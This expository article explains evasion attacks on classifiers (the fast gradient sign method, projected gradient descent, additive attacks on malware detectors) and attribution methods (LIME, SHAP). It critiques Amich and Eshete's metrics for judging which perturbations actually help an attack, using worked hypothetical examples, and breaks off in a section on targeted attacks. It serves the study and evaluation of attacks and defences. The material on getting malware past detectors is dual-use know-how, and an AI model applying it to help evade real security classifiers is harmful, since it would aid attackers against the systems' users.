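# Measuring whether adversarial changes hit the features that drive a classifier's prediction

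## Evasion attacks and explanations of single predictions

A classifier is a program that assigns a label to an input, such as "malware" or "harmless" to a file, or a digit to a scanned numeral. In an evasion attack, someone alters an input so that a trained classifier gives it a wrong label. Researchers usually score these attacks by how often they succeed. But one attack may alter hundreds of features of a single input, and even a successful attack can include alterations that didn't help or that worked against it. Amich and Eshete (2021), in *Explanation-Guided Diagnosis of Machine Learning Evasion Attacks*, proposed sorting the alterations by whether they push the prediction away from the true label, towards it, or neither way. Their proposal builds on research into evasion attacks and into methods that explain a single prediction by estimating how much each input feature contributed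 to it.

### Altering an input

An input is a list of d numbers, x = (x₁, …, x_d). Each number is a feature, such as the brightness of a pixel, the size of a file, or a 1 or 0 for whether a program calls a certain system function. The classifier f assigns the input a label, f(x). Most classifiers first compute a score for every label, often a probability, and output the label with the highest score. With two labels, a single score and a threshold are enough. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) wrote the score as g(x) and labeled an input "legitimate" when g(x) is below zero and "malicious" otherwise.

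An attack adds a list of numbers δ = (δ₁, …, δ_d) to the input x and produces x′ = x + δ. Each nonzero δᵢ changes one feature. If the classifier f labels x correctly, f(x) = y, then x′ is an adversarial example when f(x′) ≠ y and x′ is close to x. "Close" usually means a size limit, ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, where ‖δ‖ is some measure of the distance between x and x′. Under one common measure, the L∞ norm, only the largest change counts, so every pixel of an image may change by up to ε at once. *TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes bounded attacks, which make the classifier's loss (a measure of how wrong its output is) as high as possible within the limit ε, from unbounded attacks, which look for the smallest δ that produces a wrong label.

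An untargeted attack on a handwritten 9 succeeds when the classifier outputs any other digit. A targeted attack succeeds only when the classifier outputs the digit the attacker chose beforehand. With only two labels, the two kinds of attack are the same because there is only one wrong answer.

Attackers also differ in what they know. In a white-box attack, they know the model's inner workings and can compute its gradient, which gives, for each feature, how fast the loss rises as that feature increases. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) credits the idea of following the gradient to two groups working independently in 2013, one of them Biggio's. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and observe the output, which is either a confidence score or just the label. According to NIST, recent methods often need fewer than 1,000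 queries. An intermediate approach is to train a substitute model, compute gradients on it, and try the resulting adversarial examples on the real target.

Three kinds of attack recur in the literature on feature-level measurement.

- The fast gradient sign method, from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, computes the gradient once and moves every feature by the same amount ε, up or down, whichever raises the loss: x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL), where L is the loss.
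- Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps of this kind and, whenever a step leaves the permitted region around x, moves the input back inside it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, restarted it from many random points and found that the final losses came out much alike, which led them to regard it as about the strongest attack that gradients alone allow.
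- Additive attacks only put things in and never take anything out. On yes/no features this means that a 0 may become a 1 but a 1 must stay a 1. The method limits the kind of change, and an attacker may choose the changes with gradients or without.

### Images and tables

Gradient attacks suit images because an attacker can change each of an image's many features slightly. Goodfellow and colleagues explain the effect with a linear score, which is a weighted sum of the features. If n features have weights of average size m, and the attacker moves each feature by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the score shifts by ε·m·n. A digit image of 28 by 28 pixels has n = 784. With m = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the score shifts by 0.784, although no pixel moves by more than a hundredth of its range. Random noise of the same size shifts the score far less, because its positive and negative effects cancel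 on average. In the best-known demonstration by Goodfellow and colleagues, a shift of 0.007 per pixel, roughly the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record, changed the label that GoogLeNet, a large image network, gave to a photograph.

Tabular data differ from images. In an example from He and colleagues, a bank's table of loan applicants mixes categories (marital status, type of employment) with numbers on very different scales, and some cells are empty. The columns depend on one another, so an attacker who edits one may produce a row that could not exist. A reader of the table can also see any altered cell, whereas a change to a pixel can be invisible.

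Attacks on malware classifiers face additional restrictions. In *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification*, Grosse, Papernot and colleagues (2016) represented each Android application as a long binary vector, mostly zeros, in which each feature is either present or absent. They allowed only additions because the altered program must still work. Biggio and colleagues wrote the same restriction for numerical features as xᵢ ≤ x′ᵢ, so the attacker may raise a count but not lower it. They also note that adding content to a PDF file can change several features at once. Attacks built for images tend to produce feature values that no real file could have when applied unmodified to such data.

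A count of changes therefore means different things in the two settings. For an image, it may include hundreds of tiny shifts to pixels that are individually almost interchangeable. Each change in a table of yes/no features is a full jump from 0 to 1 in a column with a name and a meaning.

### Attribution and the reference input

An attribution is a signed number that measures how much a feature's value supports or opposes a given label in one prediction. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, give the example of a model that predicts flu for a patient, where sneezing and headache support the prediction and the absence of fatigue opposes it. An attribution applies to the feature's current value, not to the change that produced that value.

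Whether a feature supports a prediction depends on the reference input, the point of comparison that stands for "no information". In a linear model, the attribution of feature i is wᵢ(xᵢ − rᵢ), where wᵢ is the feature's weight, xᵢ is its value in the input being explained, and rᵢ is its value in the reference input. Suppose a detector adds 0.01 to its malware score for every text string in a file, and a file has 30 strings. The string count's attribution is +0.30 against a reference of zero strings, but −0.20 against an average file with 50 strings.

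*Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) warns that attributions depend heavily on the choice of reference and that it can be unclear how to choose one. For images, a black or grey reference at least looks like an absence of content. Tabular data seldom has an equivalent, as *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) points out, and switching between zeros, means and medians can fundamentally change the attributions.

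### LIME

When a model has interactions between features, explaining a prediction takes more than a subtraction. Amich and Eshete used two methods, LIME and SHAP, which both treat the classifier as a black box. They switch features off, observe how the output changes and divide the credit for the prediction among the features. An invented detector with three yes/no features illustrates both methods. The features are whether a program starts itself when the computer boots ("autostart"), whether it contacts a remote server ("network") and whether it comes with a help file. The program whose prediction is to be explained has all three features, and the reference input has none.

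| Autostart | Network | Help file | Probability of malware | Weight in the LIME fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.90 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.30 | 1/3 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.20 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 1/9 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.30 | 1/9 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.10 | 1/9 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 1/27 |

Autostart and network are much more suspicious together than apart. Added to the bare reference, autostart alone raises the probability by 0.20 and network alone by 0.10, but the two together raise it by 0.70. The help file lowers the probability by 0.10 in every case.

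LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, fits a simple linear model to the classifier's behaviour near the input. The steps are these:

1. Describe the input by on/off switches, one per feature. For text a switch may stand for a word, and for images it stands for a patch of similar pixels, which turns grey when the switch is off.
2. Switch off random subsets of features to make variants of the input, and record the classifier's output for each.
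3. Weight each variant by its nearness to the original. The usual weight is exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance and σ sets how quickly the weights fall off.
4. Find the linear model that minimises the weighted sum of squared errors, usually with a cap on the number of features it may use. Its coefficients are the attributions.

Three features give only eight variants, so the fit can include each one once. In the table, each switched-off feature divides the variant's weight by three. The best-fitting linear model has a constant of −0.025 and coefficients of +0.50 for autostart, +0.40 for network and −0.10 for the help file.

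These add up to 0.775, slightly less than the detector's actual output of 0.80, because a linear model cannot reproduce the interaction. The coefficients also depend on σ. If the weights fell off more steeply, the coefficient for autostart would rise towards 0.60, which is how much the probability drops when only autostart is removed.

### Shapley values and SHAP

The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a payout among players who earned it jointly. Here the players are the features, and the payout is the difference between the classifier's output for the input and its output for the reference. To compute the values, we start from the reference, change the features to their input values one at a time, and credit each feature with the amount the output rises or falls when it changes. These credits depend on the order of the changes, so we average them over all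 possible orders.

| Order of arrival | Autostart | Network | Help file |
|---|---|---|---|
| autostart, network, help file | +0.20 | +0.50 | −0.10 |
| autostart, help file, network | +0.20 | +0.50 | −0.10 |
| network, autostart, help file | +0.60 | +0.10 | −0.10 |
| network, help file, autostart | +0.60 | +0.10 | −0.10 |
| help file, autostart, network | +0.20 | +0.50 | −0.10 |
| help file, network, autostart | +0.60 | +0.10 | −0.10 |
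| **Mean (Shapley value)** | **+0.40** | **+0.30** | **−0.10** |

The three values sum to 0.60, exactly the distance from the reference's 0.20 to the program's 0.80. Autostart and network have split their joint effect of 0.40 evenly. The general formula groups together the orders in which the same set S of features arrives before feature i:

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

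Here φᵢ is the Shapley value of feature i, n is the number of features, |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the output when only the features in S are on. The sum runs over all sets S that leave out i, and the fraction is the share of feature orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) on this formula. They proved that, among explanations that add up one number per feature, only Shapley values meet three conditions. The numbers must sum to the model's output, a missing feature must get zero, and a feature's attribution must not fall when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. They also showed that LIME's regression returns the Shapley values if its weights are replaced with a particular set. For three features, those weights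 are equal for the six mixed variants and infinite for the first and last rows of the table, which forces the line to pass through 0.80 and 0.20.

The exact sum quickly becomes impossible to compute as the number of features grows. Three features require eight outputs, but the 784 pixels of a digit image would require 2⁷⁸⁴, so software estimates the values from a sample.

The uniqueness proof also doesn't specify what it means for a feature to be off. The example used one fixed reference, a method Sundararajan and Najmi call Baseline Shapley in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (2019). Lundberg and Lee instead average the output over the values the absent features might have taken, given the present ones, though in practice they often simplify by treating features as independent. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) lists a third option, which fills in absent features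 according to the causal structure of the data. Sundararajan and Najmi found that the different versions give very different results, and concluded that the uniqueness theorem therefore settles little. A SHAP attribution is therefore incomplete without a description of how absent features were handled.

### One label at a time

All the numbers so far are for the label "malware". For the label "harmless", the detector's probability is one minus the figure in the table, so every attribution changes sign, becoming −0.40 for autostart, −0.30 for network and +0.10 for the help file. "This feature has a positive attribution" is therefore meaningful only when we specify the label. Ribeiro and colleagues explain each class separately for this reason.

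A classifier's probabilities sum to one, so a feature's Shapley values across all labels sum to zero if they are computed against the same reference. With two labels, a feature that opposes one therefore supports the other by the same amount. With ten, a feature that opposes one label must support at least one other, but its value for the first label doesn't show which. For example, one pixel might contribute −0.20 to the label 9, +0.25 to 8, −0.05 to 3, and nothing to the remaining seven. In a targeted attack, the attacker needs to know which labels the pixel supports, because the aim is to produce a particular wrong label.

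Amich and Eshete show the full set of signs for one image of a handwritten 9 that their attack caused the classifier to label as an 8. Before the attack, SHAP credited a large cluster of pixels with supporting 9. Afterwards, most of those pixels were neutral towards 9 or supported 8, as expected from a successful attack. However, some of the pixels that the attack had altered still supported 9.

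## What accuracy under attack leaves out

The usual scores for the attack on the handwritten 9 would have come out the same if every altered pixel had supported 8.

Suppose an attacker alters N inputs, and x′ⱼ is the altered version of input j, whose true label is yⱼ. Post-attack accuracy is the share of attacked inputs that the classifier still labels correctly, and the evasion rate is the share that it mislabels:

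post-attack accuracy = (number of inputs with f(x′ⱼ) = yⱼ) / N

evasion rate = (number of inputs with f(x′ⱼ) ≠ yⱼ) / N = 1 − post-attack accuracy

Papers differ in which inputs they count. He and colleagues' linear model for the Higgs dataset labeled only 64% of rows correctly before any attack, so an evasion rate over all rows would start at 36%. *How Worst-Case Are Adversarial Attacks?* (Rossolini, 2026) compares attacks with random noise only on images that the classifier labels correctly beforehand. Amich and Eshete report the drop in accuracy, so they give 89.95% for a malware classifier that falls from 96% to 6.05%, although it mislabels 93.95% of the attacked files.

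Both scores need only labels, so they work for any classifier and any attack, and they measure how often a given attack succeeds. Researchers have also used them to expose many weak defenses. Olivier and Raj (2023), in *How Many Perturbations Break This Model?*, recount how early defenses held up against some attacks and then failed against others, so researchers now prefer to test with the strongest attacks they have. Low accuracy under a single attack is enough to refute a claim of robustness, but high accuracy is weaker evidence for one, because a better attack might still find an alteration that works.

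### The argument against relying on them

Amich and Eshete argue that the evasion rate can give a false sense of an attack's success. Their argument has four steps:

1. Both scores depend only on the label that the classifier gives to the finished input.
2. An attack usually changes many features of that input.
3. Some of those changes may have no effect on the prediction, or may push it back towards the true label.
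4. Two attacks can therefore have the same evasion rate even though one makes far better changes than the other.

Step 1 is true by definition, and there is good evidence for step 2. On tables of purely numerical data, He and colleagues found that the fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent altered about 80 to 100% of the columns in most cases.

Step 3 depends on the attack. If the score is linear, none of the fast gradient sign method's changes can work against the attacker. If the model has interactions between features, a gradient computed at the original input can point the wrong way once other features have changed. When an attack chooses its changes at random, there is no reason to expect all of them to help the attacker. Amich and Eshete attacked digit images with random background noise and judged an average of 36% of changes to be misdirected across all their classifiers.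 The accuracy of that figure depends on the accuracy of the attributions they used.

Two hypothetical attacks show how step 4 can happen. Both target a malware detector that adds up a score and labels a file as malware when the score is above zero. Of 100 malicious files, 90 start with a score of 0.90 and 10 start with 1.50.

| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Changes per file | 3 | 40 |
| Changes that lower the score | 3, by 0.40 each | 25, by 0.08 each |
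| Changes that raise the score | none | 15, by 0.06 each |
| Total effect on the score | −1.20 | −1.10 |
| Score of the 90 files after the attack | −0.30 | −0.20 |
| Score of the 10 files after the attack | 0.30 | 0.40 |

Each attack fools the detector on 90 files, which gives an evasion rate of 90% and a post-attack accuracy of 10%. But attack B makes 28 more changes than it needs on each of those files. Just 12 of its helpful changes would lower the score by 0.96, which is enough to bring the score below zero.

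### Whether wasted changes matter

An attacker or defender who only needs to know how exposed a system is to a particular attack can rightly object that only the attack's success matters. A malware author whose file gets past the detector has no reason to mind that 15 of its changes were counterproductive, because the file does the same harm either way.

Accuracy under attack is less useful for someone who wants to know why an attack fails or how it could improve. In the example, both attacks fail on the same 10 files, but for different reasons. Attack A has no misdirected changes to remove and would need to find more good ones. Attack B would succeed if it dropped its 15 misdirected changes, because the score would fall from 1.50 to −0.50. A defender who saw only the 90% figure would underestimate what a slightly more careful version of attack B could do.

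Some experimental evidence supports this use in diagnosis. When Amich and Eshete restricted their attacks to features that had supported the true label beforehand, post-attack accuracy fell further on all eight classifiers. This result supports using attributions to choose changes before an attack more directly than it supports counting misdirected changes afterwards to identify what went wrong.

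Wasted changes may also make an attack more costly. Itzhakev, Giloni and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Key Challenges of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Tabular Domain*, argue that the number of altered features reflects how feasible and costly an attack on real records would be. This is plausible for a loan application, where each false entry may need a supporting document, but much less so for a digital image, where software can alter 40 pixels as easily as 3. Amich and Eshete did not measure costs, and they chose their attacks partly for their speed. Counting the changes would in any case reveal most of the difference between 3 and 40.

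Amich and Eshete suggest that an attack with many misdirected changes "might perform poorly" on other kinds of features or images, such as color pictures or off-center digits. This is a conjecture, and they didn't test it by moving attacks between settings. It could well be false for some attacks, since a method that makes many redundant changes might hold up better after losing a few than one that relies on only three.

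### How many alterations succeed

Olivier and Raj criticize accuracy on different grounds. They start from worst-case accuracy, the share of inputs for which no permitted alteration produces a wrong label. A defense could remove 99% of the successful alterations around every input and still have a worst-case accuracy of zero, the same as with no defense, because an input counts as a failure if even one successful alteration remains.

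Their alternative, adversarial sparsity, measures how much freedom an attacker needs before an attack works. For attacks that may move every pixel value by up to ε, the procedure is as follows:

1. Shift every pixel value by the full ε, up or down at random.
2. Put the pixel values in a random order.
3. Let the attacker reset the first m values in that order, while the others keep their random shifts, and find the smallest m for which the attack succeeds.
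4. Repeat with new random choices, usually 100 times, and average the results.

A high average means that successful alterations are rare. If k successful alterations are spread evenly among all possible combinations of shifts to an image with n pixel values, the average varies roughly as n − log₂k, so halving k raises it by about one. For attacks with a limit on Euclidean distance, Olivier and Raj replace m with an angle. They pick a random direction and measure how far the attacker must turn from it to find a successful alteration.

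Olivier and Raj tested the measure on CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs with 3,072 pixel values each. An undefended network had a sparsity of 56.8. Compressing the images as JPEG files raised it to 80.9, and smoothing neighboring pixels raised it to 77.7, but strong attacks reduced accuracy to zero in all three cases. The defenses therefore removed some successful alterations without fully protecting any input. Neither defense increased sparsity for attacks with a limit on Euclidean distance.

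Networks trained on attacked images all had a sparsity above 200 on the pixel-value measure, but those with higher accuracy under attack often had lower sparsity. One network with a post-attack accuracy of 47% had a sparsity of 277, while another with 66% had 202. Olivier and Raj calculate sparsity only over inputs whose classification an attack can still change, and they suggest that better training protects the easiest inputs first, which leaves the most vulnerable ones in the average. They still think accuracy should probably remain the main score for comparing strong defenses.

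Adversarial sparsity's final average can't show which of an attack's pixel changes helped, because step 2 uses a random order to treat all pixels alike.

### Comparison with random noise

Engineers also use attacks to judge how a classifier will cope with accidental disturbances, such as noise from a camera sensor. Rossolini examined whether a successful attack indicates how the classifier will handle random noise of the same size. In one test he tried as many as 700,000 random alterations per image and counted the image as misclassified if any of them caused an error. The attacks still caused errors on far more images, except when ε was large.

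Rossolini's measure, directional perturbation risk, covers the range between pure noise and an attack. Let v be the attack's perturbation δ rescaled to length one. The procedure draws a random vector centered on κv, rescales it to the size of δ, adds it to the original image, and checks whether the classifier mislabels the result. The risk is the share of draws that cause an error, which he estimated from 256 draws per image. At κ = 0 the draws are pure noise, and as κ grows they approach the attack.

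Rossolini proposes κ = D^(1/4) as a reference point, where D is the number of values in the image. For photographs from ImageNet, a large image collection, κ is about 19. The random part of the vector has a length of about √D, or nearly 400, so a push of 19 towards the attack leaves the result mostly noise. The choice of κ is partly a convention, and he describes it as empirical.

He applied the measure to 2,000 ImageNet photographs and the image network ResNet-50, allowing each pixel value to change by at most 8/255. Projected gradient descent with 20 steps fooled the network on 100.0% of images, but its risk at the reference point was only 3.1%. MI-FGSM, an iterative version of the fast gradient sign method that carries momentum from one step to the next, had the same success rate and a risk of 11.8%. The original one-step method fooled the network on 90.9% of images, but its risk was higher,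 at 14.4%.

Attacks with the same evasion rate can thus differ almost fourfold in how well they survive added noise. This supports the general complaint that the rate hides differences in quality, but the noise disturbs all the pixels together, so it tests only the quality of the alteration as a whole. A low risk could come from an attack with many misdirected changes or from one whose changes all help but only in an exact combination.

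### Alterations that change the true label

Evasion rates usually assume that the true label stays the same. If an attacker adds enough ink to a 9, however, it becomes an 8, and a classifier that outputs 8 has made no mistake. Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2026), in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, separate these cases with three error rates for problems with two labels:

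- Robust error is the share of inputs for which some alteration within the size limit makes the classifier's label differ from the original true label.
- Consistent robust error counts only alterations that leave the true score unchanged. The true score is the quantity that determines how likely each label really is.
- Consistent boundary error also requires the classifier to have been right before the attack.

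Each rate adds a condition to the one above it, so it can't be larger. Keeping the true score fixed is stricter than keeping the true label fixed, so the consistent rates may leave out some attacks that preserve the label.

Suppose an input has two features, x₁ and x₂, and its true label is positive whenever x₁ is above zero, but the classifier has learned to use the sign of the score x₁ + 0.5x₂. For the input (0.10, 0.30), the score is 0.25 and the classifier is right. Lowering the features by 0.21 and 0.11 gives (−0.11, 0.19) and a score of −0.015, so the classifier outputs "negative". This counts towards robust error even though the true label is now negative too. A consistent attack must leave x₁ unchanged and lower x₂ by more than 0.50, a change more than twice as large.

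In general, if w is the classifier's weight vector, a consistent attack of Euclidean size ε exists when ε‖w⊥‖ is at least the absolute value of the classifier's score. Here w⊥ is the part of w perpendicular to the true weights, which is what the classifier has learned wrongly. In the example, its length is 0.5.

Vilucchio and colleagues calculated how these errors change as a linear classifier is trained on more examples per feature, using normally distributed data. Robust error and consistent robust error start at the same value, but consistent robust error falls faster. Simulations with 500 features matched the theory. An evasion rate that mixes the two kinds of attack would therefore underestimate how much the extra data had helped against attacks that leave the true score unchanged. The result applies to linear classifiers, and the definition requires a true score, which nobody can write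 down for photographs or malware.

The consistency test also applies to the alteration as a whole. If an attack changes two features, one change may raise the true score and the other may lower it, but the attack is still consistent if these shifts cancel.

### Measures for tables

For tabular data, researchers have mostly tried to measure whether someone would notice an attack. He et al. combine the success rate with several such measures. One of these, sparsity, is the number of altered features, and a low value is good for the attacker. It is unrelated to Olivier and Raj's measure of the same name.

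The attacks differed widely in which columns they altered. On MiniBooNE, a physics dataset with 50 numerical columns, the gradient attacks altered most columns, while the Carlini and Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest alteration that works, altered between 5% and 28% of them. In tables that mix numbers with categories, most attacks on neural networks changed the numbers and very few of the categories. Projected gradient descent was the exception and altered about half of the category columns.

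A low count of altered features doesn't always mean that an attack is effective. Against a linear model on two of the datasets, the Carlini and Wagner attack altered no features, so it couldn't cause any errors. The count has to be read together with the success rate, and even then it weights changes that help the attack and misdirected changes equally.

Sensitivity takes account of how much each column normally varies. He and colleagues divide the size of each change by the column's standard deviation and add up the results:

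sensitivity = Σᵢ |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| / sᵢ

Here sᵢ is the standard deviation of column i. A change of 0.1 adds 5 to the total if the column's standard deviation is 0.02, but only 0.4 if it is 0.25. Each change has its own term in this sum, as it would in a measure of which changes helped, but the term depends only on the data. It would be the same if the classifier ignored the column.

Itzhakev and colleagues argue that success rates and the size of an alteration don't show whether the altered row still makes sense. If an attacker changes a patient's weight, the body mass index in the same row must change to match, even if the alteration is small. They call this coherence and test for it with an anomaly detector that compares the attacked row with ordinary rows of the class that the model now predicts. For example, a falsified loan application that the model approves is compared with genuine approved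 applications. An odd combination of values might pass as normal if it were compared with applications of all kinds.

They add a second check that uses SHAP to compare the attributions for the attacked row with those typical of the predicted class, and flags the row if the model seems to have reached its decision in an unusual way. Of all these measures, this one comes closest to assessing individual changes, because it starts from one signed number per feature. But it evaluates the whole pattern of attributions, including those for features the attacker never touched. A row can therefore pass even if several changes were misdirected, or fail because the combination is rare even though every change helped.

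## Counting correctly directed and misdirected changes

Amich and Eshete also work from one signed number per feature, but they look only at the features that the attacker changed. For each attacked input, their method has four steps:

1. List the features whose values differ between the original input x and the attacked input x′.
2. Explain the classifier's output for x′ with LIME or SHAP, separately for every label.
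3. Look up each changed feature's attribution for the true label. The change is correctly directed if this number is negative, misdirected if it is positive, and neutral if it is zero.
4. Divide the counts by the number of changes.

They call correctly directed changes "positive perturbations" and misdirected ones "negative perturbations". The names refer to the attacker's goal, so a positive perturbation has a negative attribution for the true label.

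### The four measures

Two of the measures describe a single attacked input. Per-sample perturbation precision (PSPP) scores how far its changes are correctly directed, and per-sample perturbation error (PSPE) is the share that are misdirected:

PSPP(x′) = ½ · [ (1/(k − 1)) · Σ_{c ≠ y} pos(x′, c)/P(x′) + neg(x′, y)/P(x′) ]

PSPE(x′) = pos(x′, y)/P(x′)

Here y is the true label, k is the number of labels, and P(x′) is the number of changed features. For any label c, pos(x′, c) is the number of changed features whose attribution supports c, and neg(x′, c) is the number whose attribution opposes it. The sum runs over the k − 1 wrong labels.

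PSPP is the average of two shares. The wrong-label share is the fraction of changes that support a given wrong label, averaged over all wrong labels. The true-label share is the fraction of changes that oppose the true label.

Amich and Eshete's formulas work only if pos and neg count changed features alone, although their list of symbols defines both as counts over all the features of an input. Under that definition, if an attack made 10 changes and 60 untouched features also opposed the true label, the true-label share could reach 7, yet they state that PSPP lies between 0 and 1.

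Suppose a malware detector has two labels and an attack makes 10 changes to a file. Afterwards, 4 of the changed features oppose the label "malware", 3 support it and 3 have an attribution of zero. The same 4 features support "harmless", so both shares are 4/10:

PSPP = ½ · (0.4 + 0.4) = 0.4

PSPE = 3/10 = 0.3

The scores add up to 0.7, and the remaining 0.3 is the share of neutral changes. With two labels, PSPP and PSPE sum to 1 only if no change is neutral, so neither can be calculated from the other.

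The other two measures describe a whole attack on N inputs. The high-correlation rate (HCR) is the share of inputs that evade the classifier and also have a PSPP above a threshold τ. The average perturbation error (APE) is the mean PSPE:

HCR = (number of inputs with f(x′) ≠ y and PSPP(x′) > τ) / N

APE = (1/N) · Σ PSPE(x′)

Amich and Eshete set τ to 0.5 based on observations from their experiments. Despite its name, the high-correlation rate does not use a correlation coefficient.

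The next table applies the formulas to four hypothetical malware files.

| File | Correctly directed | Misdirected | Neutral | Evades the detector | PSPP | PSPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 3 | yes | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 9 | 1 | 0 | yes | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | yes | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 8 | 2 | 0 | no | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Three of the four files evade the detector, so the evasion rate is 75%. Only file 2 both evades and exceeds the threshold, so the HCR is 25%. The APE is (0.3 + 0.1 + 0.5 + 0.2)/4, or 27.5%.

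### Reading HCR and APE

File 3's PSPP equals the threshold, τ. The formula excludes it, but Amich and Eshete also describe a "high-correlated" input as one whose PSPP is between τ and 1, inclusive. Counting File 3 would double the HCR to 50%. Ties like this are common when an attack makes only a few changes, since any file with one correctly directed change and one misdirected change has a PSPP of 0.5.

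File 1 has more correctly directed changes than misdirected ones, 4 against 3, but it still falls below the 0.5 threshold because its neutral changes count in the denominator. Amich and Eshete describe the threshold as deciding whether an input has more correctly directed or more misdirected changes, but that description holds only for two labels and no neutral changes.

File 4 has good changes but doesn't evade, so it lowers the HCR just as a file with bad changes would. The HCR can't exceed the evasion rate. An attack that evades on 40% of inputs, with every change correctly directed, has an HCR of 40%. So does an attack that evades on all inputs but exceeds the threshold on only 40% of them. An analyst can tell these attacks apart by dividing the HCR by the evasion rate, which gives 100% for the first and 40% for the second.

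Amich and Eshete don't always keep to this definition. They conclude from an average HCR of 55% that the other 45% of attacked inputs are only loosely correlated with their changes, but under the formula that 45% also includes every input on which the attack failed. Some of their figures are inconsistent with the formula. One malware classifier still labels 56.06% of files correctly after the attack, so at most 43.94% can have evaded it, but they report an HCR of 95.03%. Even if the accuracy figure also covered an equal number of harmless files that nobody attacked, the limit would be only about 88%. They may have divided by the number of evading inputs instead of all attacked inputs, or left out the condition that the input must evade.

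The APE has no threshold and doesn't depend on whether the attack succeeds, but it gives every input the same weight, however many changes the attacker made to it. In the table, file 3 has 2 changes and file 1 has 10, yet both count equally in the average. Of the 32 changes in all four files, 7 are misdirected, which is 22%, while the APE is 27.5%. An APE of 36% therefore means that on average 36% of an input's changes are misdirected, not that 36% of all changes are.

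Both per-input scores are undefined if an attack changes nothing, because P(x′) is then zero. This can happen when the classifier already mislabels the input and the attacker stops at the first wrong label. Whoever computes the averages has to decide whether to leave such inputs out.

The earlier hypothetical attacks A and B show that two attacks can have the same HCR but different APEs. All 3 of attack A's changes lowered the malware score, while 15 of attack B's 40 raised it. If each attribution has the same sign as the effect of the change, which is not true in general, attack A has a PSPP of 1 on every file and attack B has a PSPP of 25/40, or 0.625. Both values exceed the threshold, and both attacks evade on 90 of 100 files, so each has an HCR of 90%. The APE is 0% for attack A and 37.5% for attack B.

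### How many changes count as neutral

The share of neutral changes depends partly on the explanation method. When LIME limits the number of features in an explanation, every other feature gets an attribution of exactly zero. If the limit is 10 features and an attack changes 40, at least 30 changes are neutral. With two labels, the PSPP then can't exceed 10/40, or 0.25, and the HCR is zero however well the attacker chose the changes. The PSPE can't exceed 0.25 either, so the attack would also appear to make few errors.

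SHAP values estimated from samples, by contrast, are rarely exactly zero. A pixel that has no effect on the prediction may get a value of +0.0001 or −0.0001 by chance, and it then counts as a full misdirected or correctly directed change. Treating all values within a band around zero as neutral, such as those between −0.001 and +0.001, would solve this. But the width of the band would be one more setting to choose, and a wider band lowers both PSPP and PSPE.

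### More than two labels

With two labels, the wrong-label share and the true-label share are equal, so averaging them changes nothing. With ten labels, they can differ widely, and the average becomes hard to interpret. The table below shows three hypothetical attacks on an image of a handwritten 9, each with 10 changes. A neutral change here has an attribution of zero for every digit.

| Changes to the image | True-label share | Wrong-label share | PSPP | PSPE |
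|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 10 oppose 9 and support exactly one wrong digit | 1.00 | 0.11 | 0.56 | 0 |
| 8 oppose 9 and support exactly one wrong digit; 2 are neutral | 0.80 | 0.09 | 0.44 | 0 |
| 2 oppose 9 and support all nine wrong digits; 8 support 9 and also eight wrong digits | 0.20 | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.80 |

The attack in the top row makes no errors, but its PSPP is only ½ · (1/9 + 1), or 0.56. Each change supports one of the nine wrong digits, so on average only a ninth of the changes support any given wrong digit. This penalty is strange because an attacker needs just one wrong digit to score higher than the 9. An attack that used all its changes to make the image look like an 8 would also get 0.56.

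If two of the ten changes are neutral instead, the score is ½ · (0.8/9 + 0.8), or 0.44. This is below the threshold, so the image doesn't count towards the HCR, even though none of its changes is misdirected.

The attack in the bottom row is much worse. Eight of its ten changes support the true label, but each of them also supports eight of the wrong digits and so adds to the wrong-label share. This is possible if the remaining wrong digit's attribution is negative enough for the attributions to sum to zero. The PSPP is the same as for the attack without errors, but the PSPE is 0.80. Their sum is 1.36, so with more than two labels PSPP and PSPE can also add up to more than 1.

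We can work out how demanding the threshold is. Suppose a share s of the changes oppose the true label, each of these supports m wrong labels, and the rest are neutral. Then

PSPP = (s/2) · (1 + m/(k − 1))

and the score exceeds 0.5 only if s is greater than (k − 1)/(k − 1 + m). With two labels, more than half of the changes must be correctly directed. With ten labels, the requirement is more than 90% if each change supports one wrong digit, more than 75% if it supports three, and more than 50% if it supports all nine. With 1,000 labels and one supported wrong label per change, it is more than 99.9%.

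An HCR for a ten-digit classifier therefore can't be compared with one for a malware detector. The PSPE and APE don't have this problem because they use only the attributions for the true label. The true-label share, used alone, would also be comparable across classifiers, and it gives sensible values of 1, 0.8 and 0.2 for the three attacks in the table.

### Targeted attacks

For a targeted attack that aims at the wrong label t, Amich and Eshete keep only the changes' attributions for t:

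PSPP for target t = pos(x′, t)/P(x′)

PSPE for target t = neg(x′, t)/P(x′)

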